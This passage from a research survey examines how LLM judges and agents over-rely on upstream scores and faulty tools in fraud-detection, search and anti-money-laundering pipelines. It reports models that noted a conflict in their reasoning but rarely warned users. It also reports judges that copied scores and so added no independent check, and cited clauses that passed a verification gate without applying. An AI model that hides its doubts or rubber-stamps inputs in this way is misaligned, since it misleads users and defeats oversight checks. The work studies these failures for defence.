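On this evidence, a contaminated score of 12 on a fraudulent headphones order could be more dangerous than an 82 on a legitimate one, because the low score gives the judge little reason to search further. The Infobip results complicate this comparison, because a low prior score in that experiment resembles an alarm, and most of the judges followed it. One likely reason is that a code alarm identifies a line to inspect, whereas a prior score of 2.3 gives the judge nothing specific to check. Code reviews also had the smallest average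 shift in the Infobip experiment, 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text.

A prompt that appears to work on one set of functions may not work on another, as Liu and Gao found when they looked for a remedy. Describing assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions from 64% to 82% in the original set, but only from 38% to 45% in a second set, a difference that chance could explain. Printing the cited line of code beside each note did not help either, even when the line contradicted the note.

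Separating checking from judging helped. One request checked every claim against the code, and the auditor then received the confirmed notes and a list of the refuted claims. On 300 unseen pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, gained six points, which might be chance. In development tests, removing the refuted claims without telling the auditor helped less than showing that the code contradicted them. The method doubles the number of requests, and it needs something to check the claim against. A judge can't refute "risk score: 12" by rereading the order, because the order doesn't contain the calculation.

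### The apparent source of a false claim

How much a model discounts a claim can depend on where the claim seems to come from. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting false claims into conversations about well-established facts in mathematics, physics, history, chemistry and geography, keeping each claim the same but varying how it was presented. The table gives the share of later replies that accepted the false claim.

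| Presentation of the false claim | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| The conclusion of an argument | 0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| A paper cited by the user | 0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| A document retrieved by the system | 0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| An instruction to treat it as true | 0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

Gemini accepted a claim from an academic source almost three times as often when the system seemed to have retrieved it as when a user cited it. Upstream scores normally reach a judge through the system, so they may arrive in the form this model accepted most often. The bottom row is weaker evidence about belief, because a model may just be following the instruction. The 23.5% figure is also unstable, since Gemini rejected the user's paper every time in a small test with more random output.

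GLM later returned to the truth in 94.5% of the conversations in which it had accepted a false claim at least once, compared with 73.9% for Gemini. Each model then accepted the falsehood again in more than 80% of the conversations where it had recovered, so a single correct reply is poor evidence that a model has discarded a bad input.

GPT-5.4 Mini accepted none of the ten false claims in 500 conversations, so not all language models defer. But each claim contradicted a fact that the model had almost certainly learned in training. Giovanny and colleagues also found a limit to this resistance in the related GPT-5.4 base model. In a shortened test, it answered "1 + 1" with 2, but switched to 1 when given a false earlier answer.

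### When judges ignore what they receive

Some judges discount an input even when told to follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked thirteen judges to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge that followed its instructions would accept an answer that matched the wrong reference and reject the correct answer.

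Many judge models did not follow a wrong reference as instructed. On science questions, when the original reference was replaced with a randomly chosen wrong one, GPT-4o's accuracy in following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5 mostly followed the instruction, with at least 95% accuracy on all four sets of questions. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, where a model's training gives less certain answers.

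These judges discounted the reference according to their own knowledge, which helps when that knowledge is right and the reference is contaminated. Step-by-step reasoning could strengthen this tendency in GPT-4o. On the science questions, it widened the gap between following correct and random wrong references from 48.7 to 66.2 percentage points. But with plausible wrong references on questions mostly about people, it narrowed the gap from 10.9 to 2.3 points.

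Lee and colleagues' results are more consistent with the others than they first appear. A judge tends to resist a value that contradicts a firm answer of its own and to accept one when it has no such answer. It has no firm answer for an unfamiliar customer's fraud score, so its resistance to a wrong scientific fact is weak evidence that it would discount a wrong score of 82.

### Whether following the score is rational

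A defender of these judges could argue that they are behaving sensibly. The discounting formula gives a score no weight only if it is pure noise. Suppose valid scores lead to the right decision 95% of the time, contaminated scores 50% of the time, and the judge alone is right 85% of the time. Always following the score gives an accuracy of

$$0.95(1-q) + 0.50\,q$$

This is higher than 85% as long as fewer than about 22% of scores are contaminated. An experiment that inserts only false scores measures the harm of deferring to them but omits the benefit of deferring to accurate scores.

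Some of the experiments do show those gains. In Shah and colleagues' test, each judge raised false alarms on between 6 and 9 of 48 valid documents without a complete record. With a complete record, three judges raised none and Claude Opus 4.5 raised 4.

The objection also applies to the Infobip experiments. The prior scores were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine evaluations, so the judges had no way to identify them as random. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that the judgements were not independent. In the compliance test, GPT-4.1 without labels was right in 215 of the 441 cases and the classifier in 219, so there was no obvious reason for GPT-4.1 to favour its own judgement over the classifier's.

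But average accuracy is the wrong measure if the later stage exists to catch failures of the earlier one. In the example above, if a bug contaminates every score for three days, a judge that always follows the score would be right 50% of the time on those days, while an independent judge would still be right 85% of the time. A shop might accept slightly worse decisions in a normal week to keep a second check that works when the scores are contaminated. How much accuracy it should give up depends on how much harm a bad day does, which the formula leaves out.

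Experiments can also distinguish reasonable trust in a score from a failure to discount it. The auditors of the cryptocurrency pipeline changed the score and held the rest of the case fixed, which measures how far a judge follows a score but not how far it should. Liu and Gao's design can also show that the trust was misplaced, because the auditor's job was to find flaws and it had the evidence needed to refute the false assurance. Trusting the tool to save effort defeated the purpose of the audit, though it might be reasonable in other settings.

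The judge can also be told that the score should not count. GPT-4.1's rating of the relativity summary still fell by 0.46 points after it received that instruction. Trust in a usually accurate score cannot justify this, so it is a clear failure to discount, though in one model on one text. Shah and colleagues' warning left more room for judgement, because an incomplete record is still useful. A careful judge would have kept using the record for the documents it described correctly, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini largely stopped using it.

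The most direct test would state the error rate and vary it, which neither Liu and Gao nor the Infobip researchers did. For the headphones order, an experimenter could tell the judge how often a working model gives high scores to fraudulent and to legitimate payments, and that a fault replaces 0%, 10% or 50% of scores with values that are high half the time. If the other evidence implies a 20% chance of fraud, the judge's estimates after a high score should be about 71%, 57% and 31% respectively. If the judge answered 71% every time, it would be ignoring the error rate. It could also overcorrect by dropping to 20% as soon as a fault is mentioned, even though the scores are still informative.

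## When an AI agent should rely on an upstream model, and what it falls back on

If the judge rejects the score of 82 for the headphones order, it still has to approve or decline the payment. Its fallback is whatever it uses instead of that score, such as the address and purchase history, a second model, a fixed rule or a person's decision. Selective reliance means using an upstream output when it is more likely to be right than the fallback, and using the fallback otherwise.

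This requires both a signal of unreliability and a usable fallback. Suppose a fault contaminates a fraction q of scores. Valid scores lead to the right decision with probability v, contaminated scores with probability w, and the fallback with probability f. A warning signal, which makes the judge switch to the fallback, fires for a fraction t of contaminated scores and a fraction m of valid ones. Compared with always following the score, the judge's accuracy changes by

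$$q\,t\,(f-w) \;-\; (1-q)\,m\,(v-f)$$

The first term is the gain from rejecting contaminated scores, and the second is the loss from rejecting valid ones. With v = 0.95, w = 0.5 and f = 0.85, as in the earlier example, accuracy rises by 1.9 percentage points if 10% of scores are contaminated and the signal flags 80% of those and 10% of valid scores. If the fallback is right only 60% of the time, the same signal lowers accuracy by about 2.4 points, and even a perfect signal would add only one point.

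### An agent that copied a graph model

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) tested whether an LLM agent relies selectively on a specialised model. The agent had to sort research papers into 40 subject classes from the title and the start of the abstract. It could call a graph neural network, which classified each paper partly from the papers linked to it by citations. One call returned the network's label and its confidence. Another returned an anomaly score. According to the tool's description, a higher score meant the network was more likely to be wrong. A third call estimated how likely two papers were to be linked. The agent could make up to six calls.

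With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, the final answer matched the network's label for 97.6% to 99.2% of papers, depending on how many of the linked papers belonged to the same class. Without tools, the same model matched the agent's answer only 17% to 37% of the time. In 83% of queries, the agent read the label and made no other call, so it never retrieved the anomaly score.

To measure how much accuracy this deference lost, Wang and Vemuri ran two more agents, one that could look up the known classes of up to ten linked papers and one with no tools. They then calculated the accuracy of a perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever any of the three agents has it.

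| Linked papers in the same class | Agent with graph network | Agent with class lookup | Agent without tools | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

The agent with the network fell short of the perfect selector by 12, 18 and 22 points, though the selector's score is inflated because three attempts at a question will sometimes include a lucky guess. Under Wang and Vemuri's protocol, this agent did not have the class lookup tool, although they describe the lookup as an alternative it left unused. Its only alternative to the network was to judge the paper from its text, which was less accurate in every row. Copying the network was therefore a sensible general policy, and much of the loss in the last row comes from which tools the agent was given.

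Wang and Vemuri also looked for a selector that could work without knowing the answers. One rule used the class lookup when enough of a paper's linked papers shared a known class. It raised accuracy in the last row from 71% to 83% but lowered it in the first from 29% to 18%, so overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. The best selector they tested used four warning signs, including the network's confidence, and reached 53.7% overall. The perfect selector reached 65.6%, so the best one recovered about a third of the possible gain. On a second collection, made up of Wikipedia articles, the best selectors recovered only 12% to 14% of the possible gain. None of the selectors used the anomaly score, so the experiment doesn't establish that reading it would have helped the agent.

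Agreement with the network rose with model size, from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The 0.5-billion model could barely call the tool. The rise from 1.5 to 3 billion hardly shows a loss of judgement, since disagreeing with the network left the 1.5-billion model 12 to 28 points less accurate than the network alone. From 3 to 7 billion, agreement changed little, but the shortfall in the last row grew from 12 to 22 points because the alternatives improved with the larger model while the network stayed the same.

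These results cover models up to 7 billion parameters. The agent also had instructions to gather evidence with its tools before answering, so the experiment measures how it used a label after requesting it. Near-total copying may also be partly specific to Qwen. In a smaller test, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with the network less often than Qwen did, on 53% and 60% of papers. They were right on 32% and 36%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always copied the network, which was right on 49%.

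### Misleading feedback compared with none

An agent can do worse with a failing tool than with no tool, even if the tool helps when it works. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* using HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent had up to eight steps to search for pages, look things up in them and give an answer. The researchers varied only whether the tool returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence, keeping the prompt, available actions and model settings the same. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

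| Model | Faithful | None | Misleading | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |

Compared with no feedback, faithful feedback raised GPT-4o's score by 13 points and misleading feedback lowered it by 50. A designer who saw only the 63-point difference between faithful and misleading feedback might assume that a broken tool can at worst fail to help, when it can also make the model perform worse than it would unaided.

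The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the break-even share of questions with misleading feedback. Above that share, the agent would do better with no feedback, assuming each question gets only one kind of feedback throughout. GPT-4o has the lowest break-even share because it answers best without feedback, so it gains less from a working tool and loses more to a broken one. Llama can barely answer these questions alone, so it has little to lose by trusting the tool.

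The misleading condition was severe, with every search returning a paragraph from a page other than the one requested. GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 steps on average, so it may often have kept searching for a useful page instead of settling on a false answer. Either way, it failed to fall back on the answers it could have given unaided. Milder errors also lowered scores. Qwen scored 9.5 when searches returned wrong pages on topics related to the question, compared with 22.3 with no feedback.

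When only the first search returned a wrong page and later ones worked normally, Qwen scored 39.1, closer to its 44.8 with faithful feedback. The agent could search again and find conflicting evidence. A judge with a stuck fraud score cannot do this, because a second request returns the same 82.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to filter out bad evidence by running each search twice and accepting the result only if the two versions were similar. Otherwise, the agent received a message that there were no results. With Qwen, no corrupted result passed the check, yet the score rose by only 0.5 to 5.9 points, depending on how common corrupted results were. Llama's score fell by 1.7 to 4.8 points. Llama scored only 2.9 without feedback, so it had little to fall back on when the check rejected evidence. With 30% of results corrupted, the check also accepted only 527 of Qwen's 1,043 sound results.

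What the agent falls back on also mattered within a single model. With 70% of results corrupted, the check raised Qwen's success rate by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions Qwen could answer without feedback. On the other 240, the rate fell by about 5 points, which could be chance. This split favours the check, because rejecting a search returns the agent to nearly the same no-feedback condition used to choose those 60 questions. Other measures of what Qwen already knew gave smaller gains in the same direction, but the results did not consistently meet the statistical threshold the researchers set in advance.

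### Suspicion that does not change the answer

An agent can suspect a fault and still fail to use its fallback. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second LLM that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They altered only the part of each output relevant to the answer. The adoption rate is how often the wrong content appeared in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same measure for questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

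| Tool with a plausible error | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising LLM | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some deference to a web search is reasonable, because a model's knowledge of who holds an office, for example, may be out of date. But the override rate was above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading altered search results. Deference is harder to defend in arithmetic, where GPT-5.4 mini solved 93.1% of the problems without help but gave the corrupted result on 49.1% of those it could solve. Adoption rates on this task ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano.

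The models' written reasoning often noted a conflict, but they still gave the corrupted answer. In the arithmetic runs where Qwen3-30B, in its reasoning mode, ended with that answer, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the correct value 73.0% of the time. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. These percentages exclude runs in which the model rejected the wrong value, so they don't measure how often noting a conflict led to a correction. Agents also tended to call the tool more often when it was corrupted, but rerunning the same code returned the same wrong number.

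The user rarely learned of these doubts. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained corrupted content carried a warning, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B expressed uncertainty early in a search, this was associated with later failure, not recovery. A downstream stage could therefore be wrong to treat a doubtful tone as evidence of checking.

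Models that suspected an error were more likely to correct their answer when they were required to check their work. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 mathematics problems and corrupted at most one tool result in each. With working tools, both models answered every graded problem correctly. With a corrupted result, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%. Both returned to 100% when a prompt told them to review their reasoning and tool use before answering. In one case, Sonnet noticed that a calculation should have given 16 instead of 88/5, repeated it and corrected the answer.

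Optional checks helped much less, and accuracy remained between 79.3% and 84.6%. The agents called one optional verifier in 7 of 54 corrupted trials and another in 19 of 55. They were nearly always right when they did, but they may have done so mainly when the error was obvious. The required review raised only one false alarm in 31 problems for each model. However, the problems were easy enough to recompute without a tool, and a repeated tool call returned the true value. In 11 of the 55 corrupted trials with a required review, the agent repeated the identical call, so some of the recovery may have come from retrying rather than spotting the error.

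General instructions to be careful had smaller effects. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare tool results with what they already knew, adoption of false search results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls preserved accuracy with correct results but reduced adoption of false ones only to 70.0%. In the formula's terms, the first instruction led models to reject more contaminated results but also more valid ones.

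Another approach is to decide beforehand whether to request an upstream model's output. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,782 calls to image tools, such as text readers and object detectors, by an agent based on Qwen3-VL-30B. The agent gave its best answer just before and just after each call. The tool's output changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. In a separate test, falsely reporting that a visible object was absent cut the average probability the model gave to seeing the object from 0.99 to 0.14. Prompting the model to distrust contradictory tool results raised this only to 0.46.

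Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to allow or skip each proposed tool call, using the question, the earlier steps and the tool's name. It cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02. Average accuracy stayed about the same, or rose 1.65 points when the classifier's training data matched the tasks, so the benefit is mainly fewer calls. The classifier predicts whether a call will be useful, but it can't detect faults that the tool has developed since the classifier was trained.

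### Tests on newer and stronger models

Yang and colleagues repeated their search test on 90 of the questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates for plausible errors ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample is too small to rank the four models, but none came close to resisting false results consistently.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested Claude Opus 5 on a simple lookup task in which it had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain. When a tool record stated a false code, Opus 5 gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When the prompt announced the records in advance, it did so in 57 of 60 trials. In another run, Opus 5 had a reliable tool for checking the code, which it used every time, and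 it never adopted a false code in 96 trials. That run also differed in its instructions, so the tool may not explain the whole change.

Opus 5 knew nothing about the invented items, so its only fallback was to abstain until the verifier gave it a better option. Using the record was arguably sensible because nothing contradicted it. Marking the record as unchecked in its metadata did not reduce false answers, which occurred in 15 of 24 trials, but correct answers from accurate records fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. In this small test, the label made the model more reluctant to answer without helping it distinguish accurate records from inaccurate ones.

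*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) reports the most favourable results for a strong model. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with an imperfect partner and decides three times whether to rely on it, check it, help it or take over. The instructions state how the partner's reliability behaves and what each action costs, so a program can calculate the choice with the lowest expected cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice at all three points in 96.9% of scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 81.5%, GPT-6 Luna in 74.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3%.

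The weaker performers often tested too much. In 32 scenarios where the best first choice was not to test the partner, Gemini tested it in 26 and Sonnet in 29. In one of these scenarios, a test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol ran it. Sol's result is good evidence that a model can rely on a partner selectively when it has the error rates and costs. A judge in a payment pipeline rarely has these figures, so the result doesn't show that Sol would reject a contaminated fraud score.

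Agents can also fail to use a reliable source. In *Nudgeability* (2026), models that could consult a free tool guaranteed to give the correct answer still answered without it on 19% to 96% of problems, depending mainly on the task.

### Whether greater capability reduces the problem

Deference rose with model size in Wang and Vemuri's experiment but fell in *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026). *The Delegation Danger Band* studied an agent that inherits working notes from the agent that created it. Every task contained enough evidence to find the answer, and the notes included a useful current conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one. With 32 copies, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters chose the outdated conclusion 45% and 51% of the time, while those with 4, 8 and 14 billion did so at most 3% of the time.

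The larger models resisted the outdated conclusion because they also had a current one to compare it with. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the current note, the 4-billion and 8-billion models followed the outdated one in 90% and 94% of cases, even though they still had the evidence for the right answer. In the original test, inheriting the notes hurt the 1.7-billion model the most, lowering its accuracy by 19 points compared with the evidence alone. The smallest model's accuracy stayed about the same, because the useful note helped it about as much as the outdated one hurt it. A family of Llama models did not show this dip at middle sizes. The largest was again the most robust, but even that model lost accuracy on a harder addition task.

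The two studies differ in how much a larger model could work out for itself. Hu and Ramachandran's models could add up the figures or compare two notes. Wang and Vemuri's agent had only a specialist's label and a few sentences of text, from which it could rarely work out the class. Wang and Vemuri measured agreement with a network, which includes cases where the network is right, so a rise in agreement can be an improvement, as it was between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Hu and Ramachandran measured whether models followed an outdated conclusion, which is always an error in their test.

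In Yang and colleagues' comparison, larger models usually adopted fewer false results, but the difference depended on the tool. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters repeated a false claim from the summarising LLM in 22.5% of cases, compared with 61.4% for the 12-billion version. In arithmetic, their rates were almost equal, at 20.4% and 21.0%.

Three of the studies tested Claude Sonnet 5. It adopted 59.3% of the false search results, corrected every corrupted calculation when a prompt required a review, and bought unnecessary checks from Chu and Huang's imperfect partners. Because the same model relied too much on its inputs in one setting and too little in another, much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from their design: whether the agent has other evidence, whether checking is optional, and whether the agent has information about error rates and costs.

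A more capable judge would probably make better use of the headphones order's address and purchase history. If it receives only the score, it has no more to fall back on than a weak judge does, for the reasons given in the discussion of detection. The comparison between GPT-4o and Llama suggests that a capable judge that does receive the evidence should tolerate fewer contaminated scores than a weak one, because by following them it gives up a better judgment of its own. To find out how many it should tolerate, the shop would need to test the judge on past orders with the score left out.

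## Whether a later stage adds an independent judgement

Testing the judge on past orders without the score would also show whether its verdict adds anything to the fraud model's score. Suppose the judge sees the score of 82 for the headphones order and returns "high risk". The verdict corroborates the score if it gives the shop more reason to suspect fraud than the score alone did. Agreement isn't enough to show this, because a judge that copied every score would always agree with the fraud model without adding any evidence.

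### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose one order in 50 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud before scoring are 1 to 49. In the earlier discounting example, a high score from a working model had a likelihood ratio of 10. Such a score raises the odds to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%.

If the judge reached "high risk" from the address and purchase history without seeing the score, its verdict might be an equally strong signal with unrelated errors. The odds of fraud would then rise to 100 to 49, a probability of 67%. But if the judge copied the score of 82, it would have returned "high risk" whether or not the order was fraudulent, and the probability is still 17%. A shop that counts the copied verdict as a second signal overestimates the probability of fraud by a factor of about four.

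In symbols, let F be a fraudulent order, L a legitimate one, A a high score and B a high-risk verdict. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid A,B)}{P(L \mid A,B)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(A \mid L)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A,F)}{P(B \mid A,L)}$$

The last fraction is the judge's contribution, and it equals 1 for a pure copy. Partial copying is nearly as bad. Suppose the judge copies the score half the time and otherwise works independently. If its independent work flags 50% of fraudulent orders and 5% of legitimate ones, the fraction is 0.75/0.525, or about 1.4, and the probability of fraud rises only from 17% to 23%.

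If the same judge returns "low risk" despite the score of 82, it can't have copied the score, so its disagreement is as informative as a fully independent judge's. The probability falls to about 10% in either case.

Copying also weakens a pipeline's protection against missed fraud. For example, a fault might give fraudulent orders a reassuring score of 12 before two later stages check them. Each stage would miss 20% of these orders if it ignored the score, but all of them if it copied the score.

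| How the two stages use the score | Calculation | Both miss the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Neither copies it | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |
| Each copies it half the time, independently | (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)² | 36% |
| Both copy it on the same half of occasions | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2² | 52% |

In both of the lower rows, each stage alone misses 60% of these orders. Testing the stages separately would give the same results in either case, so only testing both on the same orders would reveal the difference. The 52% case may be more realistic, because an order with little readable evidence makes both stages rely more on the score. Singh and Pawar's gates overlapped simply because all three ran the same program.

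### Measuring which stage made a decision

These calculations require knowing how often a stage copies. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to find out by auditing a cryptocurrency pipeline. One model in the pipeline scores each Bitcoin transaction for signs of money laundering and other illicit activity, and another scores the linked wallets. An LLM agent called the investigator gathers evidence, a second agent retrieves clauses from financial regulations, and an LLM judge gives a verdict. A gate then cancels any flag that the cited clauses do not support.

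A fixed override flags the transaction if a linked wallet scores 0.90 or more, whatever the judge and the gate return. The pipeline escalates a case to a suspicious activity report, a formal report to the authorities, only if the transaction also scores at least 0.70.

The researchers' method, decision-source attribution, reruns the pipeline with some outputs replaced. To switch a component off, they substitute a neutral output, so that the judge abstains, the gate lets everything through, or the override never fires. They fix these substitutes in advance because different choices can give different results.

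The simplest of their measures identifies the cause of one decision. The researchers take the recorded outputs for a case, switch off one component, hold the others fixed and recompute the decision. If it changes, that component was a cause. But if the judge and the override both flagged the transaction, switching off either one leaves the flag in place. The method therefore looks for the smallest number of other components, k, whose outputs would have to change before the component made a difference. Its responsibility is

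$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

When the judge and the override both flag a case, each has a responsibility of 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The full definition has further conditions that exclude false causes.

One recorded decision can be unrepresentative if the judge's output varies between runs. A measure from game theory, Shapley credit, averages over many runs and over different combinations of components. Let v(S) be the chance of a flag when only the components in the set S are switched on. With n components in all, the credit of component i is

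$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is how much switching on component i raises the chance of a flag, averaged over every order in which the components could be switched on. Suppose the override always flags a case and the judge flags it in 60% of runs. The judge adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its credit is 0.3. The override adds 1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.7.

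Shapley credit can be negative. If a judge always flags a case and a gate always cancels the flag, the judge gets +0.5 and the gate gets −0.5, even though the pipeline never flags the case. The credit reflects what a component would do in other configurations as well as in the deployed one.

The remaining measure separates the routes by which a score affects the outcome. Let Y(s_R, J(s_J)) be the outcome when the fixed rules read the score s_R and the judge reads the score s_J. If the score changes from s to s′, then

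$$\text{direct effect} = E[Y(s', J(s))] - E[Y(s, J(s))]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E[Y(s, J(s'))] - E[Y(s, J(s))]$$

To measure the direct effect of raising a score from 0.1 to 0.9, the researchers give 0.9 to the rules and leave the judge with 0.1. For the indirect effect, they give 0.9 to the judge and leave the rules with 0.1. The two effects need not add up to the total effect. If escalation requires action from both the judge and the rules, changing the score for only one may have no effect, even though changing it for both triggers a report.

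### A fixed rule earned most of the credit

The researchers applied these measures to 120 transactions. Eighty were legitimate. The other 40, which they call hard cases, were linked to a wallet labelled illicit, but only 8 of them were themselves illicit. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives each component's Shapley credit for flags.

| Transactions | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
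| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 legitimate | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the pipeline flagged a transaction 58.7% of the time, and the override's credit of 0.554 is about 94% of that total. The gate's negative credit raises this share by reducing the total. The override's share of the positive credit alone is 82%.

The judge earned credit only on the legitimate transactions, where every flag is a false alarm, and the gate cancelled most of those flags. Despite its large share, the override fired on only 4 of the 8 illicit transactions, and most of its flags fell on legitimate ones.

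To find out what the judge relied on, the researchers tested it separately with scores of 0.10 and 0.90 on otherwise identical evidence. Some of the evidence came from 28 written cases covering 14 types of money laundering. The cases were written in matched pairs, in which one case broke the rules, the other complied, and only the decisive facts differed. The rest of the evidence came from 24 real Bitcoin transactions, described by anonymous features. The table shows how many percentage points the higher score added to the share of cases flagged.

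| Judge | Written cases, deployed prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, deployed prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

A larger model or a neutral prompt helped when the judge could read the evidence. With the deployed prompt, every model followed the score every time on the Bitcoin transactions. Qwen2.5 14B's zero under the neutral prompt does not count as a success, because the model never flagged anything.

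Chaughule and colleagues acknowledge that following the score can be sensible when the features are unreadable, since the transaction model ranks cases fairly well. Following it is harder to justify in the written cases. When the researchers gave a violating case the low score or a compliant case the high one, the deployed judge followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

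This strong anchoring barely changed the pipeline's decisions. Across the 120 transactions, the deployed judge flagged none at scores of 0.1 or 0.3 and all of them at 0.7 or 0.9. Moving the judge's score across that range changed the final chance of a flag by only 3.7 percentage points, because the gate rejected nearly all of the judge's flags and the override settled the rest. The score affected escalation more, mainly through the fixed cut-off at 0.70. Its direct effect on escalation was 32 percentage points with Llama and 55 with Qwen2.5 14B. Testing a judge in isolation can therefore measure how strongly a score anchors it, but not whether the anchoring affects the final decision.

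The researchers also estimated how strongly a flag from the whole pipeline indicates wrongdoing. Among newer transactions that the transaction model had cleared, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit ones and 18 of 48 legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.23 (95% interval 0.71 to 2.14). If the probability that a transaction was illicit started at 2%, such a flag would raise it to about 2.4%. A simple statistical model using ten features of the transaction network reached a ratio of 3.19, so there was useful evidence that the pipeline's flags did not reflect. That model learned from only 56 illicit cases, and the researchers treat it as a proof of concept.

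The researchers also looked briefly at two other published systems and found similar results. OCR-APT uses a graph model to pick out suspicious activity in computer logs, then has an LLM write an attack report. When the researchers gave the LLM 26 pieces of activity, it described all of them as attacks, including the 18 benign ones. In RiskTagger, an LLM grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address looks, but the released code converts every grade into the same label. When the researchers reran identical inputs, the grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses, but the final label changed for almost none. They used a local Llama 8B model in both systems. The original models might have recognised the benign activity or graded more consistently, but RiskTagger's code would still convert every grade into the same label.

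### Missing verdicts and misapplied citations

A configuration error at first made the judge appear to do nothing. Nobody had set the length of its context window, so the server set one automatically and cut off longer prompts without warning. In a controlled rerun, the judge returned a verdict in all 120 cases with a window of about 32,000 tokens, but returned none in 70% of cases with a window of about 4,000. The pipeline still produced decisions because the override could work without the judge.

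Truncation also distorted the attribution. With the shorter window, the judge's credit was indistinguishable from zero and the gate's credit changed from negative to positive. An auditor who did not check for missing verdicts would have concluded that the judge was useless, when most of the time it had not received its full instructions. Counting the missing verdicts before analysing credit would have exposed the fault.

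The pipeline also checks that each clause the judge quotes appears in the retrieved regulations. To test whether the clauses influenced the verdict, the researchers kept the facts of the written cases and swapped in clauses about a different type of money laundering. With the score hidden, the deployed judge flagged 90% of the violating cases, down from 100% with clauses that applied. Only Qwen2.5 14B with the neutral prompt responded strongly, and its rate fell from 99% to 41%.

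Those flags were not necessarily wrong, because the facts still described a violation, but the stated grounds often were. Of the deployed judge's 123 flags under inapplicable clauses, 50 quoted one of those clauses word for word as the basis, and every quotation passed the check. Llama 3.1 70B quoted one in 103 of its 138 flags. The check only establishes that a clause exists, so a compliance officer who sees a "verified" citation still has to decide whether the clause applies to the case.

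### What hiding the score achieved

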